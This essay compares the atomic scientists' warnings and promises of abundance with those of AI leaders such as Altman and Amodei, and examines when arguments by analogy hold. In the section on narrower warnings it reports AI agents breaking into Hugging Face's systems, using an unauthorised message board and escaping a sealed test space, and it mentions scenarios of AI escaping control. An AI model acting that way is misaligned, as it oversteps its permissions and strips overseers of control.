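# Where the atomic precedent fails as a model for AI leaders' warnings and promises of abundance

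## Atomic scientists and AI leaders who warned of catastrophe and promised plenty

From about 1939 to the 1960s, physicists, officials and journalists said that nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, could end civilisation. They also said it could supply so much energy that poverty would gradually disappear. This period, known as the atomic precedent, is now a standard point of reference in arguments about artificial intelligence.

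Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis run companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Hassabis runs Google DeepMind. Each has warned that AI could bring catastrophe, and each has also said it could bring great gains in science or wealth. Their defenders and critics both cite the atomic case to support their views, so it matters what the atomic scientists warned of, what anyone promised, and whether the same people did both.

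### Fission, reactors and bombs

Fission starts when a neutron, an uncharged particle, strikes the nucleus of a heavy atom such as uranium-235. The nucleus splits into two lighter ones and releases energy, along with two or three new neutrons. Each of those may split another nucleus, and physicists call the average number that do *k*. If *k* is at least one, the process keeps itself going as a chain reaction.

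Reactor operators hold *k* at 1 with rods that absorb spare neutrons, so the same number of atoms split in each round and the heat stays steady. In a power station, that heat makes steam to drive a turbine. Bomb designers want *k* as far above 1 as possible. With *k* at 2, the number of fissions doubles each round, and a round lasts about a hundred-millionth of a second. After about eighty rounds, within a millionth of a second, about a kilogram of uranium has split and released roughly the energy of 20,000 tons of TNT.

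Few materials can sustain a chain reaction. More than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot do so on its own. Engineers either concentrate the scarce uranium-235 or leave uranium-238 in a reactor, where it absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction is called fissile material, and reactors and bombs both depend on it.

### The atomic warnings

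On 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first atomic test, seven scientists in Chicago finished a secret report for the committee advising the US Secretary of War on atomic questions. They worked at the Metallurgical Laboratory, a branch of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the bomb. James Franck, a physicist who had left Germany, chaired the group, which included Leo Szilard, who had first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, and Glenn Seaborg, a discoverer of plutonium. Eugene Rabinowitch wrote the draft.

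*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted a nuclear arms race and considered how the United States might escape one. It argued that secrecy would fail within a few years, because the basic physics was common knowledge and Soviet scientists had understood it by 1940. Buying up the world's uranium would also fail, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and was almost certain to find some of its own. Building more and better bombs than anyone else would not help either, because the weapon favoured whoever struck first, and a rival might strike because it feared falling behind. It could even plant bombs in American cities in advance and set them off together.

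They reckoned that within ten years a bomb might hold 20 kilograms of active material and split 6% of it, a little over a kilogram, with the effect of 20,000 tons of TNT. Larger bombs that still weighed under a ton could destroy more than ten square miles of a city. Other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level. (The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years later.) If governments reached no agreement, the only defence the group could think of was to scatter the country's industry and break up its big cities, which they admitted would be a staggering task.

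The scientists wanted international control of the bomb and thought a surprise attack on Japan would ruin the chance of it. They proposed first demonstrating the weapon to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. Secretary of War Henry Stimson and his advisers, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that developed the bomb, were not persuaded (Arms Control Wonk, 2011).

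In a secret report to the government, Franck and his colleagues wrote that they lived with a vision of Pearl Harbor "repeated in thousandfold magnification" in every major American city. Yet they disclaimed any authority on national or international policy. They claimed only that the war had made them a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger unknown to the rest of mankind, and that this knowledge gave them a duty to speak.

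The public warning came after Hiroshima. Veterans of the Manhattan Project formed a federation to campaign on atomic policy, which soon became known as the Federation of American Scientists. In 1946 it published a paperback of essays, *One World or None*. Ivan Oelrich, who introduces a reissue in the Federation's *Revisiting One World or None* (2007), reports that the original cost a dollar and sold a hundred thousand copies. He sums up the scientists' case as two propositions, that there was no "secret" to guard because any technically advanced country with enough resources could repeat the work, and that there was no defence because one aircraft with one bomb could now destroy a city.

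The chapter list held by the Wellcome Collection suggests the book's mood. The physicist Philip Morrison wrote "If the bomb gets out of hand", Louis Ridenour wrote "There is no defence", and Szilard asked whether an inspection system could avert an arms race. Albert Einstein's "The way out" proposed a supranational army. Some contributors were not scientists. General H. H. Arnold wrote on air power and the columnist Walter Lippmann on international control. *World War III Preview*, a 1946 review in Time, recommended the book to Americans who would like to die a natural death. It highlighted the estimate that a single bomb half a mile above Gramercy Park in Manhattan would kill 300,000 people.

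The book's forecasts have a mixed record. Oelrich credits Ridenour with foreseeing cruise missiles and the difficulty of shooting missiles down, but notes that none of the contributors anticipated the Cold War as a standoff between two blocs. They imagined several wary nuclear powers in shifting alliances, and they trusted deterrence less than later governments did. They were right about the weapon but misjudged the politics around it, which matters when someone cites them as prophets.

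### The atomic promises

The scientists who warned also made promises, though more quietly. Franck and his colleagues expected that once nations had agreed to prevent nuclear war, the wartime plants and stockpiles could be used for "power production, large engineering undertakings, and mass production of radioactive materials". One of their control schemes would have rationed uranium ore so tightly that no country could develop nuclear power. They counted this as a drawback, but added that radioactive materials would still be available for industry and research, and that these were "the main benefits which nucleonics promises to bring to mankind" (nucleonics was their word for the whole field). So in the summer of 1945, some of the people best informed about atomic energy were prepared to give up atomic power stations if safety required it.

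*One World or None* also included a hopeful chapter, on "the new power," by Gale Young, who had worked on reactor design in Chicago. Only four reactors existed anywhere when he wrote it. Oelrich finds Young's forecast short on specifics but sound on principles.

Seaborg took on both roles during his career. He signed the Franck Report in 1945, and by the 1960s he chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that made the country's nuclear weapons and promoted civilian reactors. In a March 1964 lecture in North Carolina, which the Federation of American Scientists printed in its newsletter, he described a "Third Revolution" of science and placed it alongside the democratic and industrial revolutions.

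Lewis Strauss, a financier by background, promised abundance with little caution. In 1954, as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, he told an audience of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". He also predicted the end of great famines, effortless travel by sea and air, and much longer lives as people came to understand ageing. He called this a forecast for an age of peace.

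People have argued ever since over what Strauss meant. Defenders of the nuclear industry hold that he had in mind fusion, the joining of light nuclei, but could not name it because his agency was then studying it in secret. Thomas Wellock, historian at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, disagrees in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter*. Strauss's papers contain no sign that he was hinting at fusion, and his staff had suggested topics from the ordinary reactor programme. A few days after the speech, radio interviewers asked him about commercial power from "atomic piles", an early name for reactors. He repeated the prediction and thought the day might be close. When he spoke publicly about fusion in August 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect. That remark alone is almost enough to rule out the fusion reading, since he would hardly have promised his listeners' children something he believed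 was remote.

Wellock also reports that Strauss told the same audience that a serious government body should not make predictions, and that he was about to make some "as a person". Hardly anyone who quoted him kept that distinction. William Laurence, the science reporter of the *New York Times*, heard the speech and spread the phrase in articles and a book. He wrote that within a decade nuclear fuel would probably be so cheap that only hydroelectric power could compete.

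People in the electricity business did not believe Strauss's promise. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it a myth, since fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill, and the trade journal *Electrical World* called it a delusion. James Ramey, who served on the Atomic Energy Commission, later said that nobody had taken Strauss very seriously. Ramey's recollection may be a little convenient in hindsight, but the utilities did object at the time.

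In the atomic case, the gravest warnings and the grandest promises came mostly from different people. Strauss and Laurence promised the most, and neither had designed a bomb or a reactor. The physicists around Franck predicted catastrophe in detail but promised rather little, and they made even that conditional on an international agreement that did not yet exist.

### What AI leaders have warned of and promised

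Among AI leaders the two roles sit in the same person, and often in the same month.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the best-known warning, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed it. It is far more sweeping than anything in the Franck Report and far less specific. Franck and his colleagues described a mechanism, estimated its effects in square miles and guessed at dates. The 2023 statement includes none of these details, and could hardly have done so in one sentence.

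Amodei gave more detail in his long essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), where he imagined powerful AI compressing fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten. Most infectious diseases and cancers would become curable, brain decay would slow, and people might live twice as long. Strauss had promised longer lives and victory over disease from atomic energy seventy years earlier.

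Amodei's darker companion piece, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), discusses AI systems that act on aims nobody gave them, individuals who use a model to help make biological weapons, governments that use AI to seize or keep power, and large-scale job loss. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposes remedies, calling for placing outside evaluators in AI companies and coordinating how fast the technology advances.

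Interviewed in June 2026 for Bloomberg Originals' *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*, Amodei stood by his concern that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The interviewer, Emily Chang, also asked about his estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of civilisational collapse. He did not dispute the figure, and said he thought the danger lay in the technology itself, the number of countries and companies that could build it, and the new firms that would appear if any of them stopped. These percentages are his own judgement. No calculation leads to 25% in the way that Franck's group could work from a bomb's yield to the area it would flatten. In the same interview, Amodei spoke of using AI to cure diseases that are now incurable and to make energy cheaper.

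Altman's promises are closer to Strauss's, even in their wording. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post of June 2025, he looked forward to a world in which "we'll all get better stuff". Fortune (2025) reported that a month later, in a public conversation with Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve, he said OpenAI looked "about to deliver on 'intelligence too cheap to meter'". He also said the cost of a unit of intelligence had fallen more than tenfold in each of the previous five years, which amounts to a total fall of more than 100,000-fold. Strauss had no such record in 1954, when commercial nuclear power was still a plan. The Cleveland utility's objection about fuel and bills suggests one reason to doubt that cheaper units of intelligence will make life abundant.

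By March 2026 Altman was more guarded about the phrase. At an infrastructure summit held by the investment firm BlackRock, he repeated it as a goal for AI but acknowledged that the energy industry had used it first and that it "didn't quite work". Gizmodo pointed out that he also told the audience that people would buy intelligence from OpenAI "on a meter", like electricity or water. According to Fortune (2026), he also said there that the company wanted to "flood the world with intelligence" and described data-centre campuses that draw gigawatts of power.

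The warnings have grown along with the promises. Altman told the news site Axios that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody", and four days later told the same reporter that there had never been a better time to start a company. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* set the two statements side by side. In September 2026 he gave both a warning and a promise in one appearance, at a conference run by the software company Salesforce. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that take many steps with little human direction, had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ‘the world is right to be afraid’* (2026) reports that he called the break-in "obviously a terrifying incident", and then described cured diseases and a burst of human creativity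 as the prize for getting AI right.

In a *Vanity Fair* interview published in October, he said that any danger of extinction above zero deserved to be taken very seriously. According to Infobae's *Hace cosas que no entendemos y no sabemos cómo detenerla* (2026), a Spanish-language report of the interview, he said it might begin with a serious accident that let an AI system escape and do damage across the internet, after which society might be unable to bring it back under control. In the Franck Report, by contrast, every catastrophe starts with a government that decides to attack.

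A syndicated opinion column in Mint argues, roughly, that Altman has changed his story. Early on he compared AI to nuclear power and worried about devastation, but by 2025 he was writing a blog post about a better future. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says Elon Musk Is a ‘Bully’* quotes him as saying that his statements on the need for companies and governments to work together have been "unbelievably consistent over the last decade". The columnist is right that the blog post is optimistic, but Altman was warning in public again well after he wrote it, so a change of heart explains the record poorly. He both warns and promises, and his emphasis shifts with the occasion.

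### The comparison in the leaders' own words

These men draw the atomic comparison themselves. Altman keeps a rod of depleted uranium on his desk. In *OpenAI*, a profile for *Forbes*, Nieva and Tong describe him waving a Geiger counter over it to show that it is harmless. He told them that a discovery in physics had in effect unlocked limitless energy, that people had built an atomic bomb a few decades later, and that the speed was crazy. "A few decades" is accurate if he meant the early twentieth century, when physicists first realised how much energy atoms contain, but the bomb came less than seven years after the discovery of fission in December 1938.

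He also uses the atomic case as a model for regulation. According to an essay that the news site Minval carried in Russian, he often cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities worldwide, when people ask him how to govern AI. The essay also mentions that Elon Musk, whose company builds frontier models, has called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

When *Vanity Fair*'s editor brought up Oppenheimer, Altman said he did not want to show "false modesty" and called the invention of AI "a collective effort" by a fairly small number of brilliant scientists and engineers. The Mint columnist takes this as proof that Altman enjoys the comparison. That reading is uncharitable but not absurd. In the part the columnist quotes, Altman talks about who deserves credit and does not mention the bomb.

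Amodei has thought about the parallel for longer, and Richard Rhodes's 1986 history, *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, is one of his favourite books. Asked in June 2026 whether he saw parallels between himself and Oppenheimer, he told Bloomberg Originals that he identified most with Szilard. He called Oppenheimer "a failure case", an example of the larger-than-life figure at the centre of everything, and said the world needs checks and balances on every side.

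Szilard conceived the chain reaction in 1933, helped persuade the American government to look into an atomic bomb in 1939, signed the Franck Report in 1945 and wrote about inspection in *One World or None*. Nobody else moved so completely from starting work on the bomb to trying to contain it. But Szilard never directed the project he had helped start, while Amodei runs one of the leading AI companies.

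Amodei's nuclear comparisons also extend from people to technology. He likened selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Compares AI Risks to Nuclear Weapons, Proposes Safeguards*, in Barron's, quotes his view that powerful models may soon look "less like airplanes or automobiles and more like weaponizable nuclear materials". In the Bloomberg interview, however, he had used an airline comparison himself, arguing that a company could be ten times safer than its rivals and still be unable to guarantee that its planes would never crash. Chang replied that nobody would board a plane with a 25% chance of crashing. Amodei did not contradict himself, because the airline comparison was about the firm and the nuclear one was about its product, but he clearly changes the analogy to suit the point he wants to make.

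Rhodes is unconvinced. Late in 2025 he spoke in San Francisco to Anthropic's employee book club, which had ordered a hundred copies of his history. He told The Information that the alarm over AI gave him déjà vu. He said new technologies always set off a moral panic, citing the English preachers who called coal the devil's excrement, and that societies then develop laws and customs around the technology until it becomes an ordinary human artefact. But coal is an odd comparison for the atomic bomb, and the physicists in Rhodes's own book had better grounds for alarm than the preachers did.

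## What the comparison is used to prove

People use the history of the atomic age to argue for very different things. Rhodes sees in it societies learning to live with a frightening invention, while Amodei, who admires Rhodes's book, sees a warning. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) notes that analysts have likened AI to more than fifty things, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, and that nuclear weapons seem to have become the dominant comparison. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach advanced AI first. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Both used the bomb to argue for speed, whereas Franck and his colleagues had used it to argue for restraint.

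People use the atomic case in three arguments about whether to believe what AI leaders say. They tend to state these arguments only in part, often leaving out the least certain step, so it helps to write each one out in full.

### Arguments about warnings and promises

The consistency argument is a defence against a charge of hypocrisy from people who think that no one can sincerely fear a technology and also promise great benefits from it.

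1. Scientists who built the atomic bomb warned that fission could destroy cities, and they also said it could bring great benefits.
2. They did not contradict themselves, because fission can do either, depending on the circumstances.
3. AI can also do great harm or great good, depending on the circumstances.
4. Therefore AI leaders who both warn and promise do not contradict themselves.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, came close to making this argument in 2019. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* reports that he likened AI to nuclear technology and called them rare technologies that are "both promising and dangerous". Gates was describing the technologies, not defending anyone who talks about them, but his remark supports most of the argument. The argument shows only that a person can consistently believe in both the danger and the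 benefit, and that person can still be wrong about either or both.

The credibility argument asks for more.

1. The bomb's builders warned of its danger, and they were right.
2. They were right because they understood how the weapon worked and had little to gain from exaggerating.
3. AI leaders understand their technology equally well and have equally little to gain from exaggerating.
4. Therefore AI leaders' warnings about AI deserve belief.

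When Amodei says he identifies with Szilard, he invites listeners to trust AI's builders because the physicists were right, though his own point was about checks on power. The Federation of American Scientists, the bomb scientists' old campaign group, has also taken up AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) offers lessons from the nuclear age and cites the founders' belief that technically trained people have an ethical obligation over how others apply their work. That belief gives AI's builders a reason to speak up, but it does not make them right. The physicists' record makes AI's builders credible only if they are right for the same reasons; otherwise it just shows that some experts were once correct about something.

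The forecast argument concerns the promises.

1. Promoters of atomic energy promised power so cheap and plentiful that it would transform ordinary life.
2. Atomic power came later than they promised and cost more.
3. The obstacles that held it back, or others like them, will hold back AI.
4. Therefore AI's abundance will also come late and fall short.

Altman has conceded that "too cheap to meter" did not work out for the energy industry, but he drew no such conclusion about AI. Strauss's forecast failed for particular reasons, and its failure is evidence against a new forecast only if similar reasons apply. Anyone who merely sets Altman's slogan beside Strauss's leaves the reader to assume that AI faces similar obstacles, although the argument depends almost entirely on that assumption.

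Someone who accepts both the credibility and the forecast arguments can trust the atomic warnings while discounting the atomic promises. That is fairly easy for the 1940s and 1950s, because mostly different people gave the warnings and made the promises. With AI, the same people do both, so a listener who believes Altman on danger but doubts him on abundance needs a reason other than who is speaking.

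### Nuclear institutions as a template for AI rules

Much of the writing on AI and the bomb is about which nuclear institutions to copy for AI, rather than about the people making the comparison. Altman has suggested an AI version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear plants, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). Hassabis has also pointed to the IAEA as a guide. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed an arrangement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only countries with adequate domestic AI regulation could own powerful chips.

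Whether an institution would work is a separate question from whether a warning is true. An inspection agency's success depends on what inspectors can find and what governments will accept, while the truth of a warning depends on what the technology can do and how people will use it. Franck's group was right to expect an arms race, yet the international control it wanted never came. The best-known attempt was the Baruch Plan, presented by the United States to the United Nations in 1946, which would have given an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, but its failure did not make the bomb any less dangerous.

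Critics can therefore be right that the nuclear analogy is a poor template for AI policy without refuting the warnings about AI. AI Frontiers calls policy built on the analogy "conceptually flawed", chiefly because AI is a general-purpose technology, used across most of the economy. A reader could accept this and still think Amodei is right about the danger. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks, a claim about priorities that is also compatible with the warnings.

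War on the Rocks also contrasts nuclear weapons and AI on what the US military calls "surety", meaning that weapons are safe, secure and under control. Nuclear states guard their weapons with soldiers, while AI companies make money by distributing their products as widely as possible. This difference is a good reason to doubt that the rules for storing warheads would suit AI models, but it doesn't show that the models are harmless. If anything, wide distribution makes them harder to contain.

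### What makes an argument from analogy good

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an argument by analogy as one that starts from two cases that are alike in certain known respects and concludes that a further feature of one plausibly belongs to the other. Good and terrible arguments both fit this description, and nobody has found an acceptable rule for telling them apart.

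Judging an analogy by adding a point for every similarity and subtracting one for every difference can give absurd results, as the philosopher Peter Achinstein showed. Among swans, "has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as" does among lines. In both cases, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect lines of equal length to do so.

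An extra similarity can weaken an argument from analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps something could live on Mars. Mars today is freezing, like Antarctica, but that similarity makes the argument weaker than it is for the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, because cold makes life harder to sustain.

In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out three conditions for an acceptable argument by analogy. The two cases must share some observable properties, the features they share must be causally linked in the original case to the outcome that someone wants to carry over, and the cases must not differ in any essential property. Physicists once used the flow of a fluid as a model for the conduction of heat. Hesse thought that analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat is not conserved, since conservation is central to the theory of fluids. The third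 condition is hard to apply because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects, nobody can tell which properties are essential without knowing what the analogy is supposed to prove.

In Paul Bartha's 2010 account, whoever offers an analogy must first state how the known similarities connect to the outcome in the original case, perhaps through a cause or a mathematical proof. That connection determines which features matter. A critic can then check whether the new case lacks any of them, a gap Bartha calls a critical disanalogy. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, so someone might guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Boxes differ from rectangles in many ways, such as having an extra dimension, but these differences weaken the guess only if the proof about rectangles relies on something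 that boxes don't have.

A difference between atomic energy and AI counts against an argument only if it removes one of that argument's premises. A difference that leaves those premises intact may still defeat some other argument. A successful objection shows only that the atomic case no longer supports the conclusion, which may still be true on other grounds. For example, if the credibility argument failed, that would not change how dangerous AI is.

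### A difference that matters and one that does not

Uranium is a metal that engineers need large plants to enrich, while an AI model is software. This difference is irrelevant to the consistency argument, which depends on whether a technology can bring both harm and benefit, and software can do that as well as metal can. But it is a serious problem for someone who wants an IAEA for AI, because nuclear inspectors rely on accounting for physical material. The Romanian news site Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* says that officials can track the materials for a bomb, but people can copy, transfer and adapt a model.

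A less obvious difference is that Franck's group could calculate the damage, whereas Amodei's estimate of the chance of civilisational collapse is a personal judgement. The credibility argument relies on the physicists' kind of knowledge, since its premise is that the builders were right because they understood how the bomb worked. Amodei may know more about frontier models than almost anyone alive and still lack knowledge of that kind, so this difference does remove a premise.

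Narrower warnings may have better support than that estimate. The claim that AI agents can break out of a test environment is based on a real incident, the Hugging Face break-in. According to War on the Rocks, the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board and got out of a sealed test space to obtain information they needed for their task. It is debatable how much this incident proves. The essay in Minval calls the significance of such escapes ambiguous because they have not yet caused large-scale damage.

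War on the Rocks also ties the differences it identifies to particular claims. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. The comparison holds up well as an argument against leaving such decisions to one person, but it fails as evidence that the two are equally accountable. Voters elect presidents, Congress can impeach them and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while AI executives answer to investors and shareholders.

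### Hatz's review of 43 works

Few writers are so explicit about what they want from the comparison. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, examines how scholars use it. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and reports, pairing "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control", "IAEA" and "atoms for peace". After scanning titles, abstracts and introductions and following reference lists, she kept 43 works that used nuclear history or theory to make recommendations about AI. Some study the uncertain early years of nuclear technology, while others deal with international security, treaties and agencies, or domestic safety regulation.

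These scholars acknowledge that AI differs from the bomb. AI is intangible, it has advanced with unprecedented speed, and private companies lead its development, whereas governments led the bomb's. Inspectors would find it hard to verify that anyone was obeying an agreement, and no worldwide consensus on AI's dangers exists like the one that followed Hiroshima. Most of these differences bear on whether nuclear-style rules would work, as expected in a literature about governance. The role of private companies also bears on the credibility argument, and the speed of progress bears on the forecast argument, but none of the differences weakens the consistency argument.

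Hatz's central finding is that nuclear history is useful to scholars in several ways, even if the two technologies are not closely alike. Scholars borrow concepts from it. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would attack because both would perish, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Under their scheme, a country would hold back from a bid for AI dominance because its rivals could attack its critical AI infrastructure. Scholars also look for mistakes to avoid. The philosopher Toby Ord documented how Soviet spies undermined the Manhattan Project's security, and concluded that an AI project could not rely on secrecy to keep rivals far behind while it left safety work until the last moment.

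Old proposals can also make new ones, such as an international monopoly over computing power, sound less outlandish. The physicist Niels Bohr appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt for international control of atomic energy, and a 1946 American government report proposed that countries give up an extraordinary amount of sovereignty to achieve it.

Hatz is convincing about the proposals, where the precedent is only needed to show that serious people once considered something similar. Drawing lessons from failure requires more than she allows. To conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals will reject any scheme that locks in one country's lead, one has to assume that China would see such a scheme much as the Soviet Union did. Hatz grants that these uses benefit from "some minimal commonality", but the cases have to be alike in the respect the lesson depends on. Her selection of works may also bias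 the result. She left out those that discussed the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case, or without making recommendations, and this probably excluded some of the people who find the comparison useless. She does answer several of those critics in her introduction.

Choosing a metaphor from nuclear strategy can also partly commit a writer to a forecast about AI. The columnist Andreas Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, recalls that Oppenheimer compared the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle. Game theorists often paired that image with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both gain by cooperating but each has a reason to betray the other. Players who repeat the game can reach a stable arrangement. Kluth thinks the AI race looks more like Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and crash if neither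 swerves. *Today’s AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, similarly warns that uncritically equating AI's dangers with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

### How good the nuclear record is

These arguments mostly take the nuclear side of the comparison as given. In September 2026 the American magazine *Foreign Affairs* published "The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy", the essay that Minval carried in Russian. It covers many of the differences in Hatz's list, but it also argues that the analogy makes the nuclear record look better than it is.

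In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries would have nuclear weapons within a decade, but only nine have them today, and there has been no nuclear war. According to the essay, treaties and inspectors deserve only part of the credit. South Korea and Taiwan dropped early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, including a threat to withdraw military support. Israeli air strikes destroyed the programmes in Iraq and Syria, and Sweden and Switzerland gave theirs up because of the cost. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined enough to build the bomb anyway. China and France, both recognised nuclear powers, did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992.

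Luck also played a large part in keeping the peace. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a Soviet submarine came close to using a nuclear torpedo against American ships. An American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear weapons. More recently, several arms control treaties have collapsed, as McNamara points out in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*.

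If luck explains much of the 81 years without nuclear ruin, the case for copying nuclear institutions is weaker, because it assumes that those institutions worked. Luck would also weaken the sceptic's argument that the atomic scientists were wrong to predict ruin, since they would have been closer to the truth than the quiet years suggest. Kennedy's forecast is harder to defend. He was as well informed as anyone, but he greatly overestimated how many countries would have nuclear weapons, although alarm over proliferation may have helped to bring about the treaty that limited the number.

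The same caution applies to the differences that critics list. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line fell between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology. It is responding to the popular claim that nuclear technology has a hard line between the two and AI has none. Critics need evidence about both technologies, because a simplified account of nuclear history can suggest a difference that never existed.

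### Arguing from one case

Even an accurate history of atomic energy covers only one case. According to Hatz's review, Ord notes that history offers no direct counterfactuals, so nobody can see what would have happened if Franck's group had kept quiet. Hatz also cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the early plans for international control of the bomb. They point to possible bias in the historical record and to the "n=1 problem", the difficulty of learning from a sample of one.

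Aristotle described how such arguments work. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from him, a speaker argues that Athens should not fight its neighbour Thebes because Thebes suffered for fighting its own neighbours, the Phocians. The argument depends on a general rule that wars against neighbours are bad, and the speaker has only one war to support it. The credibility argument also depends on a general rule, perhaps that people who build a dangerous technology judge its dangers correctly, and so does the forecast argument. Evidence from other technologies could support or refute these rules. Some of the works Hatz reviewed compare several fields, including aviation and biotechnology, and Rhodes attempted a rough version of this when he brought up coal.

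In science, an analogy is often only a reason to run a test. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory. He knew that metal points attracted the laboratory kind, supposed that they would attract lightning too, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." The comparison between AI and the atomic bomb can't be tested this way, because nobody can rerun the events of 1945.

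One example is enough for the consistency argument, which is only that people can warn and promise without contradicting themselves. Franck and his colleagues did both in the same report.

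## How separate atomic bombs and atomic power were

People could fear atomic bombs and welcome atomic power without contradiction, but it was harder to say whether a country could have the power without the bombs. That depends on separability, the degree to which people can build and supply a technology's useful form without its dangerous form.

A nuclear power station and an atomic bomb are different devices, but their materials overlap, as do the plants that make those materials, and much of the knowledge and trained staff can serve either purpose. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) describes "hard lines between peaceful and military use" in nuclear technology. That is close to the truth for the devices, but it becomes less accurate further back along the supply chain.

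### Why a power station cannot explode like a bomb

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235. Most power stations run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, though some reactors, including the Canadian heavy-water type, can use natural uranium. Weapons designers usually want about 90%. In reactor fuel this dilute, the fast neutrons released by fission cannot keep a chain reaction going, because the surrounding uranium-238 absorbs too many of them. Engineers therefore put water or graphite around the fuel to slow the neutrons, which makes them far more likely to split uranium-235.

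Slowing the neutrons takes time, so each round of fission in a power reactor lasts thousands of times longer than in a bomb. If the reaction runs away, the heat boils off the water or breaks up the fuel when only a tiny part of the uranium has split, and the reaction stops. A bomb works only because the fission is nearly over before the material flies apart.

A runaway reactor can still do terrible damage. In April 1986, the power of one reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, surged out of control. Steam blew the reactor apart, and the fire that followed spread radioactive material over much of Europe. But the explosion was far too small to flatten a city, and the reactor next door went back into service and ran until 2000.

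### Plants that can serve either purpose

Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically identical and differ only slightly in mass, so separating them takes large plants and a long time. The same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how far its operators carry the process. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. To reach the 4% used in reactor fuel, the operators must remove about 825 of the other atoms. To go from there to the 90% used in bombs, they need to remove only about 167 more. This count simplifies the engineering, but analysts commonly estimate that around 70% of the work of making bomb material is done by the time the uranium reaches reactor grade. A country with an enrichment plant and a stock of reactor fuel is therefore much closer to a bomb than one might assume from the gap between 4% and 90%.

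Plutonium is harder to avoid, because any reactor fuelled mainly with uranium-238 makes some. A large power reactor of the most common type produces roughly 200 kilograms a year. The IAEA treats eight kilograms as the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The plutonium is mixed into intensely radioactive spent fuel, and extracting it, which is called reprocessing, requires a specialised chemical plant.

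Graphite and heavy-water reactors are best suited to producing weapons plutonium. But ordinary light-water reactors, which use plain water and make up most of the world's nuclear power stations, can also produce plutonium that works in a weapon, according to the Dartmouth political scientist Nicholas Miller in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He quotes another analyst who calls them "nuclear bomb starter kits". The phrase fits only if a government also builds a reprocessing plant, because the reactors are no use for bombs without one.

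Klyman and Piliero call enriching uranium to bomb grade and reprocessing plutonium the two processes that "have no peaceful purpose". They are wrong about reprocessing. As Miller points out, it can reduce nuclear waste and recycle plutonium into new fuel, and Japan based much of its hope for energy independence on it. Highly enriched uranium also has uses besides bombs, since it fuels some research and naval reactors.

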